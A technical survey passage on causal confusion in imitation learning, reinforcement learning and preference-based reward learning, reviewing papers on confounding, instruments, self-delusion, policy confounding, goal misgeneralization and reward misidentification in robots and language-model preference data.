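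They distinguish three regimes. In the easy one, the network can represent the expert's policy exactly, and more data is enough. In the hard one, the network can't, and the learner reaches situations the expert never visited, so it needs more help from the expert. The "Goldilocks" regime is in between. The network still can't represent the policy exactly, but the learner visits no situation more than C times as often as the expert did. For this regime, their algorithm ALICE runs the learner in a simulator, estimates how much more often it meets each situation than the expert did, and weights the expert's recordings by that ratio. If the learner meets a pedestrian with the lamp off 30 times as often as the expert, each recorded frame of that situation counts 30 times. In the simplest case, this reduces the bound from TCε to T(ε + γ), where γ is the error in the estimated weights. ALICE requires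 no causal graph and no further queries to the expert.

The experimental support is weaker than the theoretical support. Spencer and colleagues retrained clones on standard benchmarks with 25 demonstrations and found that plain cloning did so well that ALICE had nothing to improve. On MountainCar, a clone scored −105.4 when it saw the previous action and −107.8 when it did not, while the expert scored −99.6, so the previous action did not cause the harm that de Haan and colleagues had reported there. On a simulated walking robot, seeing the previous action seemed to lower the score from 5,349 to 4,451, although results varied widely between runs.

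De Haan and colleagues' results partly support the objection. They also tested generative adversarial imitation learning, which trains a policy in the environment until its behaviour resembles the expert's, without trying to identify causes. On Hopper, the policy did about equally well whether or not its input included the previous action, though training took about 1,500 episodes. Training the learner on the consequences of its own actions can evidently remove the confusion without anyone identifying a causal graph.

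Spencer and colleagues concede that cloning can fail even with unlimited data if there is a hidden confounder, something the expert reacts to but the learner cannot observe, such as a horn. Reweighting would also fail if the recordings lacked the 20 frames at the start and end of stops.

A recent robotics result shows that the two diagnoses can be hard to tell apart. In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) leave a large pretrained robot controller unchanged and train a small network to correct it, using moments when a human operator takes over. The small network's target is the operator's action minus the controller's. They prove that if the controller's action is also one of the network's inputs, the task is equivalent to cloning the operator from scratch. The network can copy the controller's action with the sign reversed, which cancels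 it exactly, and must then produce the whole movement itself. More data would not change this equivalence.

Guo and colleagues classify this as causal confusion and remove the controller's action from the inputs. In a real socket-insertion task, their method raised the success rate from 10.0% to 53.3% with two hours of human data. The theorem alone doesn't explain this improvement, because it puts no limit on the functions the small network can compute. The controller works out its action from the same images and robot state, so for a fixed instruction an unlimited network could reconstruct the missing input. Cloning the operator would also be a good outcome if there were enough takeovers to learn from. The remedy seems to work because the network is small and the takeovers are few, which is closer to Spencer and colleagues' explanation than the label "causal confusion" suggests.

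### Choosing where the expert starts

Neither remedy suits a team that has no reward signal or simulator and whose expert can only give demonstrations. Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving*, also considered the search over graphs impractical for driving. They compressed each scene into 128 variables and, using recordings alone, selected the two whose past values improved predictions of the car's speed. In a driving simulator, their system reduced cases of the car stopping and staying stopped by more than 75%, and collisions by more than 30%, compared with earlier methods. The selected variables are the true causes only if the 128 include everything that influences speed, and the recordings cannot confirm that.

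Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, use a modest experiment that is often available. They set the starting state of each demonstration at random, let the expert take over, and test each feature of the learner's observations. The algorithm keeps a feature if some variable in the starting state is statistically related both to that feature and to one of the expert's first few actions. Otherwise it masks the feature.

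Later in a run, almost everything shares a past cause, so almost everything is related. At the first step, the only possible common cause is whatever set up the scene, and randomising the starting state removes that link. In one version of CartPole, where the expert balances a pole on a cart, a coloured square displays the previous action. At the start, the square has almost no relation to the cart's position or the pole's angle, so the algorithm masks it.

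The accompanying theorem guarantees that, as the number of demonstrations grows without limit, the algorithm will almost surely never mask a feature that influences the expert, though it may leave nuisance features unmasked. A second theorem shows that randomising the start never causes the algorithm to miss a nuisance feature it would otherwise have masked. The first theorem assumes that the causal graph stays the same over time, that the expert reacts within a known number of steps and attends only to features that reflect the true state, and that the system is faithful. It also requires each variable to keep some continuous randomness whatever the values of the others, which strictly excludes the deterministic transitions that caused the trouble in MountainCar.

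In tests, the masked policy performed nearly as well as one with its nuisance feature covered by hand. It still fell short on Reacher, a two-jointed arm, probably because the features were not cleanly separated.

### Learning from people what matters

Separating the features is difficult in robotics, where the input is usually a camera image of a cluttered table. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, apply de Haan and colleagues' search directly to the output of an ordinary image network. They prove that the equation linking the expert's action to its causes remains well defined even when the inputs influence one another. The proof does not show that the search will find those causes. With 153,600 image features, there are 2¹⁵³⁶⁰⁰ possible graphs to search.

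In the simulated task, one robot arm passes a red cube to another. Six irrelevant cubes lay on the table throughout training but were absent from the test. The standard method's success rate fell from 89% to 23%, while the version with the graph search reached 82%. Choosing the graph at random gave 48%, so practice at coping with missing features accounts for part of the gain. Training on demonstrations with varying numbers of distracting cubes reached 91% when the variety was greatest near the test conditions. That approach needs new demonstrations, whereas the search needs trial runs with a reward.

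People can also tell the robot what they were attending to. In *CIVIL*, Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025) begin by analysing the delivery robot's problem, missing coverage, for linear policies. Suppose a bowl always stands 20 cm to the left of the cup the robot should pick up. "Go to the cup", "go 20 cm to the right of the bowl" and every weighted average of the two fit any number of these demonstrations equally well. If someone then moves only the cup, 30 cm further right, a robot that weights the two rules equally will miss it by 15 cm.

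Human teachers stick small markers on the objects that matter and describe the task aloud. Software blanks out the rest of each training image, and the robot learns its policy from what is left. A second network then learns to extract the same features from complete images, so the robot can work without markers. Unmarked objects are visible again in these images, and if a bowl still always stands by the cup, the second network could use the bowl to locate the cup. Additional pictures of the objects in new positions can break this link, and they require no demonstrations.

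Ten volunteers taught a real robot arm to put a cup under a coffee machine, first with plain demonstrations and then with markers and speech added. In the five minutes allowed for each method, they gave about 11 plain demonstrations or about nine with markers and speech. With equal teaching time, robots trained with the extra information succeeded in more than 77% of tests, compared with about 40% for those trained without it. Eight of the ten volunteers had worked with robots before, so beginners might choose their markers less well.

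*GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) collects similar information by tracking the expert's eyes instead of asking. During training, a penalty pushes the network to respond most strongly to the parts of the image where the expert looked. Its improvement over plain cloning was 179% larger than the next best method's in Atari games with the previous action displayed, and 76% larger in a driving simulator.

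They also prove that nuisance variables do not affect a policy if those variables do not affect the expert's gaze and the network's internal features can be recovered exactly from the gaze. They acknowledge that neither condition holds in practice. Experts get distracted, and a driver who often glanced at the dashboard would teach the network to attend to the brake lamp. A network that kept only what the gaze reveals would also discard information it needs to act.

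## Can a learner imitate a demonstrator who sees more than it does?

The imitator misled by a brake lamp could see everything the expert used. Imitation is harder when the expert reacts to something missing from the recordings. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) gives the example of drone footage of motorway traffic, which shows each car's position and speed but not the tail lights that drivers watch.

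They reduce the example to a small model. Let Z stand for what the drone records, L for the tail light ahead and X for the driver's action, each 0 or 1. Z and L are independent fair coin flips. Action 1 earns a reward of 1 when Z and L are equal, and action 0 earns it when they differ. The driver sees both and always earns the reward. But whatever Z is, L is equally likely to match it or not, so each action appears in the recordings half the time. A clone that reproduces these frequencies exactly earns 0.5 on average, and no other rule based on Z alone does better.

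### When copying is enough

Suppose we know the causal diagram, though not the equations behind it, and the recordings omit the reward Y. Replacing the expert's decision rule with a policy π is an intervention, written do(π). The expert's performance is *imitable* if the recordings determine a policy π, using only variables the imitator can observe, such that

P(y | do(π)) = P(y)

in every model with that diagram. The imitator then earns each level of reward exactly as often as the expert. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets a looser target, that the imitator do at least as well as the expert on average.

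Zhang and colleagues' *direct-parents theorem* gives the simplest guarantee that imitation will succeed. If the imitator observes every direct cause of the expert's action, and the action shares no hidden cause with any other variable, then the imitator can succeed by taking each action as often as the expert does given the same values of those causes.

An imitator can sometimes match the expert without observing all of the causes. To check whether it can, we delete every arrow leaving the action X from the diagram, so that any remaining association between X and the reward Y comes from whatever influenced the choice. A set of variables available to the imitator satisfies the *π-backdoor criterion* if X and Y are independent given that set in the reduced diagram. The expert's performance is imitable if and only if such a set exists, and the imitating policy copies the expert's action frequencies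 given the set. This works because, given the set, the expert's choice carries no further information about anything that matters to the reward, so the imitator does just as well by drawing its own action from those frequencies. In the tail-light example no set qualifies, because the light influences both the action and the reward.

*Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) gives an example in which a valid set does exist. A driver can hear car horns, but the imitator has only cameras. The traffic in front, behind and to the side is each in state 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a horn sounds when an odd number of the three are 1. The driver takes action 1 exactly when the horn sounds, which always earns a reward of 1. An imitator with all three views can work out whether the horn is sounding and also earn 1. Without the side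 camera, the other two views give no information about the horn, so every policy earns 0.5 on average.

Extra inputs can also make imitation worse. In one of Zhang and colleagues' simulations, the imitator could observe the speed of the car in front and whether a car to the left was braking. The left car's braking depends on the hidden tail light and the weather, and the weather also affects the reward. This braking is therefore a collider, and a policy that uses it creates an association between the expert's action and the weather. A policy that used only the front car's speed reproduced the expert's reward distribution almost exactly, with a distance of 0.0018 (0 is a perfect match), while a policy that used both inputs had a distance of 0.2937.

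### Matching performance without knowing the objective

An imitator can match an expert's average reward even when the recordings cannot identify how much reward a policy earns. Suppose an expert picks action 1 at random in 70% of cases. Action 1 always gives the result W = 1, the other action always gives W = 0, and the reward depends only on W. The expert earns 0.7 on average if the designer wants W = 1, and 0.3 if the designer wants W = 0. An imitator that also picks action 1 in 70% of cases earns the same average as the expert under either objective. But the recordings don't show what always choosing action 1 would earn, which is 1 under the first objective and 0 under the second. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the action affects the reward and the reward is unrecorded, the diagram and the recordings cannot identify a policy's effect on the reward.

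Successful imitation is therefore no evidence that the learner has found the intended objective. The learner reproduces the expert's performance, including the mistakes, and has no basis for improving on it.

Identifiability also does not imply imitability. In a variant of an example from the same paper, the expert's action copies a hidden coin, W matches the action in 90% of cases, and the reward is 1 when W matches the coin. The expert therefore earns 0.9 on average. If the rewards are recorded, the formula from the diet study identifies the expected reward of every policy the learner could follow, because the action affects the reward only through W. That expected reward is always 0.5, so no such policy matches the expert.

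### Help from the data and from special circumstances

The π-backdoor criterion uses only the diagram, but the recorded probabilities sometimes make imitation possible when the criterion fails. Zhang and colleagues describe an expert who chooses action 0 in 82% of cases and gets a good outcome in 82% of cases, with a hidden factor affecting both. Copying the expert's frequencies would give a good outcome only about 70% of the time. The identification formula shows that always choosing action 0 gives a good outcome 82% of the time, so the imitator can match the expert's results by acting differently from the expert.

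This method needs a recorded outcome. If the reward is not recorded, a *surrogate* can replace it. A surrogate is an observed variable that carries all of the action's influence on the reward. A policy that reproduces the surrogate's distribution also reproduces the reward's.

Jamshidi, Akbari and Kiyavash (2023), in *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations*, use the fact that some influences disappear in certain circumstances. A driver may follow a speed limit that the imitator cannot see, but in heavy traffic the limit makes no difference, so the imitator can safely copy the driver then. In their business example, hidden demand affects both a firm's prices and its sales, except in a recession, when the firm sets prices without regard to demand. Records from recessions therefore show how price affects sales, which are a surrogate for profit. In a simulation of a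 more general version, the expert earned an average reward of 1.367, their algorithm 1.358, and two simple cloning methods about 1.19 each.

Without the extra knowledge, a single independence test is enough to decide whether imitation is possible. Jamshidi and colleagues prove that with it the question is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast on every diagram. They instead check the π-backdoor criterion separately in each context. Imitation is possible only if every check passes, and passing them all is sufficient if the variables that define the contexts have no causes outside that group.

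### Several decisions in a row

Most tasks involve a series of decisions, and the usual backdoor criterion for a series of actions does not guarantee imitation. Kumor and colleagues give a counterexample that satisfies the criterion. The expert's first action copies a hidden coin flip (0 or 1). A signal then is 1 if that coin differs from a second hidden coin and 0 if they match, and the expert's second action copies the signal. The reward is 1 when the two actions and the second coin include an even number of ones, which is always true for the expert. An imitator must choose its first action without seeing the first coin, and earns 0.5 on average whatever it does.

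Their *sequential π-backdoor criterion* checks each action, starting from the last, in a diagram redrawn so that all later actions follow the imitator's rules. An action passes if the observations available at that time satisfy the π-backdoor criterion in that diagram, or if the action no longer influences the reward. The second condition covers mistakes that a later action makes harmless.

The criterion is sufficient because imitating the last action leaves the distribution of rewards unchanged, and the same argument applies to each earlier action, back to the first. To prove that it is also necessary, Kumor and colleagues show that whenever the criterion fails, there is a model with the same diagram in which no imitator can reproduce the expert's distribution of rewards. In one such model, the expert's action copies a hidden coin flip, a later signal copies the same flip, and the reward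 depends on whether the action and signal match. The imitator must act before the signal appears, so it matches only half the time.

These are worst cases. Kumor and colleagues also drew 10,000 random models for each of four diagrams. In the diagram where imitation is impossible, the reward from cloning with all available observations differed from the expert's mean reward by only 0.19% on average. Successful imitation therefore can't be guaranteed when a diagram fails the criterion, but the actual loss may be small.

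### Treating a guess as evidence

Hidden information causes another error when a model trained to predict an expert's actions starts generating actions itself. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes a game with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. The expert is told where the prize is and opens that box every time. In the records, the expert opens each box half the time and always finds a prize. P(prize | a) = 1 is correct for the expert, because the expert's choice reveals where the prize is. If the model picks a box at random, the same formula still gives a probability of 1, but the correct value is P(prize | do(a)) = 1/2.

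This is *self-delusion*, in which a model treats its own action as evidence about a hidden fact that had no influence on the action. Let θ be the hidden fact, a the action and o the outcome. The mistaken and corrected updates are

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a).

The correction treats the action as an intervention, which removes the factor P(a | θ). The outcome still counts as evidence.

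In a second example, one of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the model starts with no preference, plays machine 3 and loses. The mistaken update raises the probability that machine 3 is best from 20% to 33%, because the expert would have been six times as likely to play it if it were. The corrected update lowers the probability to 8%. Under the mistaken update, each further loss on machine 3 doubles the odds that it is best. In one of Ortega and colleagues' sample runs, the uncorrected model played machine 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and won five times, although machine 1 was best. In all three corrected runs, the model was playing machine 1 by the end.

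Language models can make the same error with text. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) describes a model that is unsure who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". The model's next input includes a statement that Maxwell is the author.

Ortega and colleagues propose a training method in which the model chooses an action, the expert shows what they would have done at that point, and the training penalty depends on how likely the model was to choose the expert's action. Recordings alone, however many, are not enough for this method because they don't show how the same episode would have continued after a different action. Ortega and colleagues leave learning from recordings alone as an open problem. The error matters less when observations quickly reveal the hidden fact. Even the corrected model finds the frog on its first attempt only half the time, but it can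 learn from the result.

### Noise that nobody sees

Sometimes the expert doesn't see the hidden influence either. *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a pilot trying to fly a quadcopter straight in a persistent wind. The wind pushes the aircraft off course and also alters the recorded heading, so position and action share a hidden cause.

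A simplified calculation shows how badly this can mislead a clone. The quadcopter starts 1 metre to the right or left of its path (Z = 1 or −1), and a gust u, also 1 or −1, moves it to s = Z + u. The pilot steers back by half the distance, but the gust also affects the recorded action, a = −0.5s + u. At s = 2 the gust must have been 1, so the recorded action is 0. The action is also 0 at s = −2 and averages 0 at s = 0, so a clone would learn not to steer at all.

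The starting position Z can serve as an *instrument*, a variable that is independent of the noise, is related to the current state, and affects the action only through that state. When Z = 1, the average position is 1 and the average action is −0.5. When Z = −1, they are −1 and 0.5. Averaging removes the effect of the gusts and recovers the pilot's rule, which is to steer back half a metre for every metre off course.

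Swamy and colleagues extend this idea to neural networks, using past states as instruments. In two simulated walking tasks, their methods nearly matched the expert given enough data, and clearly beat cloning. Their approach assumes that the noise is added to the intended action. Without that assumption, the data give only upper and lower bounds on the expert's rule. The longer the noise persists, the older the past state used as an instrument must be, and the less informative it is about the current state.

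Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, allow for both kinds of hidden variable. In their airline example, the people setting profit margins know about seasonal demand, which the data omit, while fluctuating operating costs alter the final price without their knowledge. The recorded action is

aₜ = π_E(sₜ, uₜᵒ) + uₜᵋ,

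where π_E is the expert's policy, uᵒ is what only the expert sees, and uᵋ is noise that nobody sees. If noise k steps apart is independent, then the history up to time t − k, written hₜ₋ₖ, is a valid instrument. The imitator's policy π_h uses the full history hₜ and must satisfy the *conditional moment restriction*

E[aₜ − π_h(hₜ) | hₜ₋ₖ] = 0.

In other words, the policy's errors must average zero whatever the earlier history was. The history can also help the learner infer uᵒ, such as whether it is high season. Shao and colleagues bound the imitator's shortfall over T steps by T²(cεν + 2δ), where ε is the learning error, ν measures how weak the instrument is, c depends on the noise, and δ is the uncertainty about uᵒ that remains given the history. More data can reduce ε but not δ.

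In the simulated ticket market, with 40 recordings of 500 steps each, cloning did little better than acting at random, even when it used the history. Shao and colleagues' method came closest to the expert. At k = 20 the history is too old to reveal much about current demand, so their method did about as well as one of Swamy and colleagues' methods, which does not try to infer uᵒ. Because the data generally cannot confirm the value of k, *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables* (2025) adds a first stage that looks for a valid instrument.

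Using history may also bring back self-delusion. After deployment, the history contains the imitator's own actions, and a policy trained on the expert's history may treat them as evidence of what the expert knew. The risk should be small when the states alone reveal uᵒ.

### Longer tasks

The sequential criterion becomes hard to use over a thousand steps, because the set of relevant observations can grow with every step. In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) solve it exactly for a short stretch of k + 1 steps and reuse the solution as a sliding window. They prove that the resulting sets of observations satisfy the full criterion if causal influences, including hidden ones, reach back no more than k steps and the causal structure is the same at every step.

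They combine the window with two existing learning methods, SQIL and IQ-Learn. SQIL gives the expert's recorded steps a reward of 1 and the learner's own steps a reward of 0, then applies ordinary reinforcement learning. In one test, a simulated four-legged "ant" crosses a maze in wind, with a compass that the wind disturbs. In another, a humanoid crosses a maze during earth tremors, with a vibration sensor. The causal methods ignore the compass and the vibration sensor, while the others use all inputs.

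| Success rate (%) | Expert | Causal IQ-Learn | Causal SQIL | Causal cloning | Best non-causal method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium maze | 87.6 | 84.3 | 90.7 | 77.9 | 0.0 |
| Ant, large maze | 55.9 | 58.9 | 45.0 | 39.8 | 0.0 |
| Humanoid, medium maze | 33.8 | 19.1 | 24.7 | 10.4 | 5.4 |
| Humanoid, large maze | 7.0 | 3.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 5.0 |

The ant results are decisive, but in the large humanoid maze even the expert rarely succeeds, and the differences are within the margin of error. The theorem does not guarantee any of these success rates, because the imitator also lacks other information that the expert uses, such as the ant's orientation. Tagor and colleagues acknowledge that this breaks the full condition for imitability.

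While the wind and tremors followed the same pattern as in the expert's recordings, the non-causal versions of SQIL and IQ-Learn did about as well as the causal ones. They sometimes seemed better, because the disturbed sensors helped to predict the expert's actions. They failed only when the pattern changed, so a developer who tested them under the original conditions would have had no reason to remove the compass. Tagor and colleagues knew to exclude it because they had built the simulation and could supply its causal diagram.

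## Do rewards and human preferences remove the ambiguity?

In *reinforcement learning*, an agent tries out actions and adjusts its behaviour to the numerical rewards that follow. If it chooses using only what it observes, nothing hidden can influence both the choice and the outcome except through those observations. Each action is then an intervention, and its effect can be measured by averaging the rewards that follow it in situations that look the same to the agent. In the prize-and-frog game, for example, an agent that opened boxes at random would learn the correct probability of finding the prize.

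But an agent intervenes only on what it controls. A delivery robot that tries every drop-off point learns that leaving parcels on the lawn earns no reward. Every parcel it leaves at the door also lands on the mat, so its trials cannot show whether the reward depends on the door or the mat. If the robot could also move the mat, it could test the two separately, but it would have little reason to do so because it already earns the full reward.

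### Habits that create correlations

An agent can also make its own data less varied as it learns. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, call one consequence *policy confounding*. Their example is a maze with a green goal and a purple goal. A coloured signal, visible only at the start, shows which goal gives a reward of 1. The other goal gives −1. The agent learns to take the upper path after a green signal and the lower path after a purple one. From then on its location reveals the colour, so it can forget the signal and still reach the right goal every time. When Suau and colleagues added a patch of ice that made trained agents slide from one path to the other, the agents could no longer choose correctly.

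The signal always determined which goal would pay. The agent's habit makes the signal determine the path as well, so the signal becomes a common cause of location and reward. For the formal definition, let Φ(s) be the features of situation s that the agent still uses, which in the maze means its location. A policy π confounds Φ if, for some situation and action a,

R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a),

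or if predictions of the next situation differ in the same way. The left side is the reward while the agent follows π. On the right, someone sets the features from outside, so situations that π never reaches count too. For an agent that walked to the green goal by its usual route, the goal pays 1. For an agent that someone placed there regardless of the signal, it pays either 1 or −1. Suau and colleagues prove that if an agent following π can predict rewards and next situations from fewer features than the environment as a whole requires, π confounds that smaller set.

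In the imitation problems, the misleading correlation came from someone else's behaviour, but here the learner helps to create it. *Breaking Habits* (2025) draws the same contrast. An observer who saw the agent slide to the lower path and head for the purple goal might also be misled, concluding that it wanted purple when it had only lost track of which goal would be rewarded.

More varied experience weakens the habit. Suppose accidents put the agent on the wrong path in 10% of episodes. An agent that relies on location then earns an average reward of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, while one that remembers the signal earns 1, ignoring the small penalty for each step. In Suau and colleagues' experiments, agents trained with PPO, an algorithm that learns only from the current policy's trials, became worse at handling the ice as their habits formed. Replacing 20% of their actions with random ones prevented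 this. DQN, which also reuses stored trials, needed no added noise when it stored 100,000 steps. When it stored only 10,000, the stored steps came mostly from recent, habitual behavior, and performance on the ice fell. Random actions were not enough in another maze, where the agent had to fetch a key before opening a door.

### Learning from recorded rewards

Many systems can't experiment freely, because a mistake might wreck a car or injure a patient. *Offline reinforcement learning* instead trains an agent on a fixed set of recorded actions and the rewards that followed. In *Can Active Sampling Reduce Causal Confusion in Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Gupta, Rudner and colleagues (2023) tested whether such an agent does better if it studies the informative records more often. One version trained several networks to estimate the value of each action and sampled a record more often when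 the networks disagreed about it. Another favoured records with large prediction errors. Neither version requires anyone to identify the misleading feature in advance.

In a traffic simulation, a yellow tile lit up whenever the vehicle in front had stopped. Obeying the tile instead of the traffic light gave the right action in 98% of the data. With uniform sampling, an agent that could see the tile needed four times as many training steps to do as well as one that couldn't. Active sampling removed nearly all of this delay. In a maze task, the data contained 6,000 episodes with the goal in the top-right corner and 200 with the goal in a random location. Active sampling matched uniform sampling's best score in half the steps, though both ended at about the same level.

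The gain was larger in Enduro, an Atari racing game with the previous action displayed on the screen. Active sampling raised the best score by about 40%, and with 70% of the data it still beat uniform sampling with all the data. Gupta and colleagues chose Enduro after trying 20 Atari games and finding this kind of confusion in only a few, so the size of the gain is not typical.

These results suggest that some causal confusion comes from how training uses the data rather than from what the data contain. However, active sampling can't supply missing cases, so it would not have helped without the 200 episodes with random goals. It can also oversample records that are hard to predict only because they are noisy.

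When a simulator can generate new situations, training can search for those that separate a proxy from the intended objective. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, compare this approach with ordinary training. If total rewards lie between 0 and 1, a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly loses at most 1 in the situations that separate the two and nothing in the others. When a fraction α of training situations separate them, the policy therefore falls short of the best policy by at most α on average. If training accepts any policy within ε of the best, and α ≤ ε, it may return the proxy-seeker. With stray mats at one house in a thousand, a robot that always goes to the mat earns 0.999 on average, which satisfies a tolerance of 0.01. Like Friedl and colleagues' lemma, this shows that the failure is possible but doesn't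 show how often it happens.

The alternative uses *regret*, the gap between what a policy obtains and the best obtainable. An adversary picks the situations where the current policy's regret is greatest, and training tries to minimize that regret. The adversary would send the mat-seeking robot only to houses with stray mats, where its regret is 1 rather than 0.001. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of the optimum for this objective is also within ε of the best in any mixture of the available situations. The guarantee requires a simulator that can produce the separating situations and a reward that is correct in them. In their experiments, policies trained with existing regret-based methods pursued proxies less often than those trained in the ordinary way, but the problem was not eliminated.

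### Rewards learned from comparisons

For many tasks nobody can write down a correct reward. *Preference-based reward learning* asks people to compare pairs of recordings and fits a reward function r to their answers. The usual model sets the probability that someone prefers recording B to recording A at

P(B preferred to A) = exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

Reinforcement learning then trains a policy to maximise r. Errors in r matter more at this stage, because training favours whatever behaviour scores highest, including behaviour that human raters never compared.

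In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) measured the damage in simulated robot tasks with known rewards. They recorded a skilled policy with varying amounts of random action mixed in, then used the true reward to label the better recording in every pair. The table gives results for 52,326 comparisons. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm must touch a target, and the other two tasks involve helping a patient.

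| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

Poor optimisation does not explain the failures. In Feeding, the policy trained on the learned reward scored 277 on that reward, while the successful policy scored 124. On the true reward, the policy trained on the learned reward scored −27 and the successful policy scored 129.

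The feeding robot should bring a spoon to the patient's mouth. Let d be the spoon's distance in front of the mouth, with negative values behind it. The intended reward decreases as |d| increases, but the learned reward decreased as d increased. The two agree in front of the face, and few if any recordings showed a spoon behind the head. For a spoon 20 cm behind the mouth, the rule −|d| gives −20 and the rule −d gives +20, so the robot could increase its learned reward by carrying the spoon past the patient's face.

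This is an unusual case of missing coverage because the spoon's position does affect the reward, but the model extrapolated that effect wrongly beyond the data. Removing irrelevant inputs therefore did little for Feeding. It helped greatly in Reacher, where performance fell almost in proportion to the number of irrelevant inputs. In the Reacher recordings, faster joint movement was slightly associated with higher reward, and the trained arm folded itself up and spun.

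More data helped some tasks more than others. As the number of comparisons rose from 780 to 7,140 and then 52,326, success in Feeding rose from 5.7% to 43.7% and then 60.3%, but success in itch scratching never exceeded 1.3%. On a simulated running task, whose reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, 7,140 comparisons were enough for the learned reward to agree roughly with the true one. Larger networks helped steadily only in Feeding with the largest dataset. In one case, a larger network matched the true reward better on the recorded behaviour but worse on the behaviour that optimisation produced.

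Tien and colleagues also varied the labels. One simulated user skipped any pair in which both recordings were poor, which is a form of selection. The resulting reward model was at least as accurate on new comparisons as one trained on error-free labels for all pairs, but led to far worse behaviour. In another test, they hid the food from the reward model. Success on the Feeding task fell from 97% to 4%, and the robot spilled the food on its way to the mouth. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without seeing the food either, so a robot may need information to learn a goal that it doesn't need to achieve it.

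Collecting comparisons of the new behaviour, including the spinning arms, may not fix the problem. In a preliminary test, Tien and colleagues did this for 50 rounds, and the policies still performed poorly.

### Asking for reasons

A single comparison shows which recording someone prefers but not why. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) adds a short reason to the comparison, such as "the cube is larger". In the paper's tasks, a robot should handle the larger of two cubes, and within each task the larger cube always has the same colour in training. A language model turns the reason into a direction in the space where the reward model represents recordings. Training then makes the part of the representation along that direction account for the preference, and penalises any difference in reward that comes from the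 rest of the representation.

Hwang and colleagues swapped the colours and tested the models on camera images. After training on two tasks, an ordinary model chose the correct recording in the picking task only 16.7% of the time, well below chance, because it was judging by colour. Their method reached 70.7%. With four tasks, the ordinary model reached 53.3% and their method 96.0%. In a version without images, raising the number of comparisons from 200 to 2,000 per task barely helped the ordinary model. A model given reasons for only a quarter of the pairs still reached 78.3% accuracy in the picking task, compared with 54.0% for a model trained on that task without reasons.

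The reason probably helps by linking tasks. The larger cube was red in some tasks and blue in others, but the same reason applied to both, so size fits the reason in every task and no single colour does. If the larger cube had always been red, the model could have learned that "larger" meant red. A program generated all the preferences and reasons in these tests, and people's explanations would be less consistent.

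### Preferences about text

Developers of language models use comparisons in much the same way. A user sees a prompt x and two answers, y and y′, and picks one. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, ask when such records reveal what people would choose for texts they never saw. Let L(x; y, y′) be 1 if a user would prefer y and 0 otherwise. Three assumptions are sufficient:

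- *Consistency*: the recorded choice is the one the user would make when shown those texts.
- *Unconfoundedness*: the texts a user sees are independent of the preferences that user would express.
- *Positivity*: every combination of prompt and answers has some chance of appearing.

Together they give

E[L(x; y, y′)] = E[L | X = x, Y = y, Y′ = y′],

so the average recorded choice equals the average choice people would make if someone assigned them those texts. Under the usual preference model, this identifies the difference in reward between two answers to a prompt. It does not identify the rewards themselves, because adding the same amount to both would leave every choice unchanged.

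No dataset comes close to covering every possible text. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore replace positivity with the assumptions that a limited set of features, such as topic, accuracy and tone, captures everything that affects the reward, and that every combination of those features can occur. The model can then predict the reward of an unseen answer from seen answers with the same features. But somebody has to know those features or learn them from the data, and a model that learns them may again pick up features that only correlate with the reward.

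Even an imperfect correlation between two qualities lowers a model's accuracy when they conflict. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar built a reward that gave truthfulness a weight of one quarter and instruction-following three quarters, then varied the correlation between the two in 15,000 training comparisons. They tested each model on pairs in which one answer was more truthful and the other followed instructions better. Accuracy on these pairs fell from 64.5% with no correlation to 57.8% at a correlation of 0.9, while accuracy on data like the training set fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%. In a simple version with normally distributed scores, conflicting pairs make up half of the data at zero correlation and 14% at 0.9. Unlimited data would therefore still remove the ambiguity, but a finite sample contains few of these pairs.

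Letting users write their own prompts causes a different problem. Suppose half of a chatbot's users are doctors, who prefer a technical answer 90% of the time, while other users prefer one 30% of the time, whatever the question. Doctors write 80% of the specialist questions and 20% of the everyday ones. The records then show that users prefer a technical answer for 78% of specialist questions and 42% of everyday ones, even though the kind of question doesn't affect anyone's preference. Assigning questions to users at random would give 60% for both.

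Recording each user's profession would also remove the confounding, as recording generosity did for the householders. Positivity must then hold within each group, so doctors and non-doctors must each ask both kinds of question. This is much less likely when users write their own prompts.

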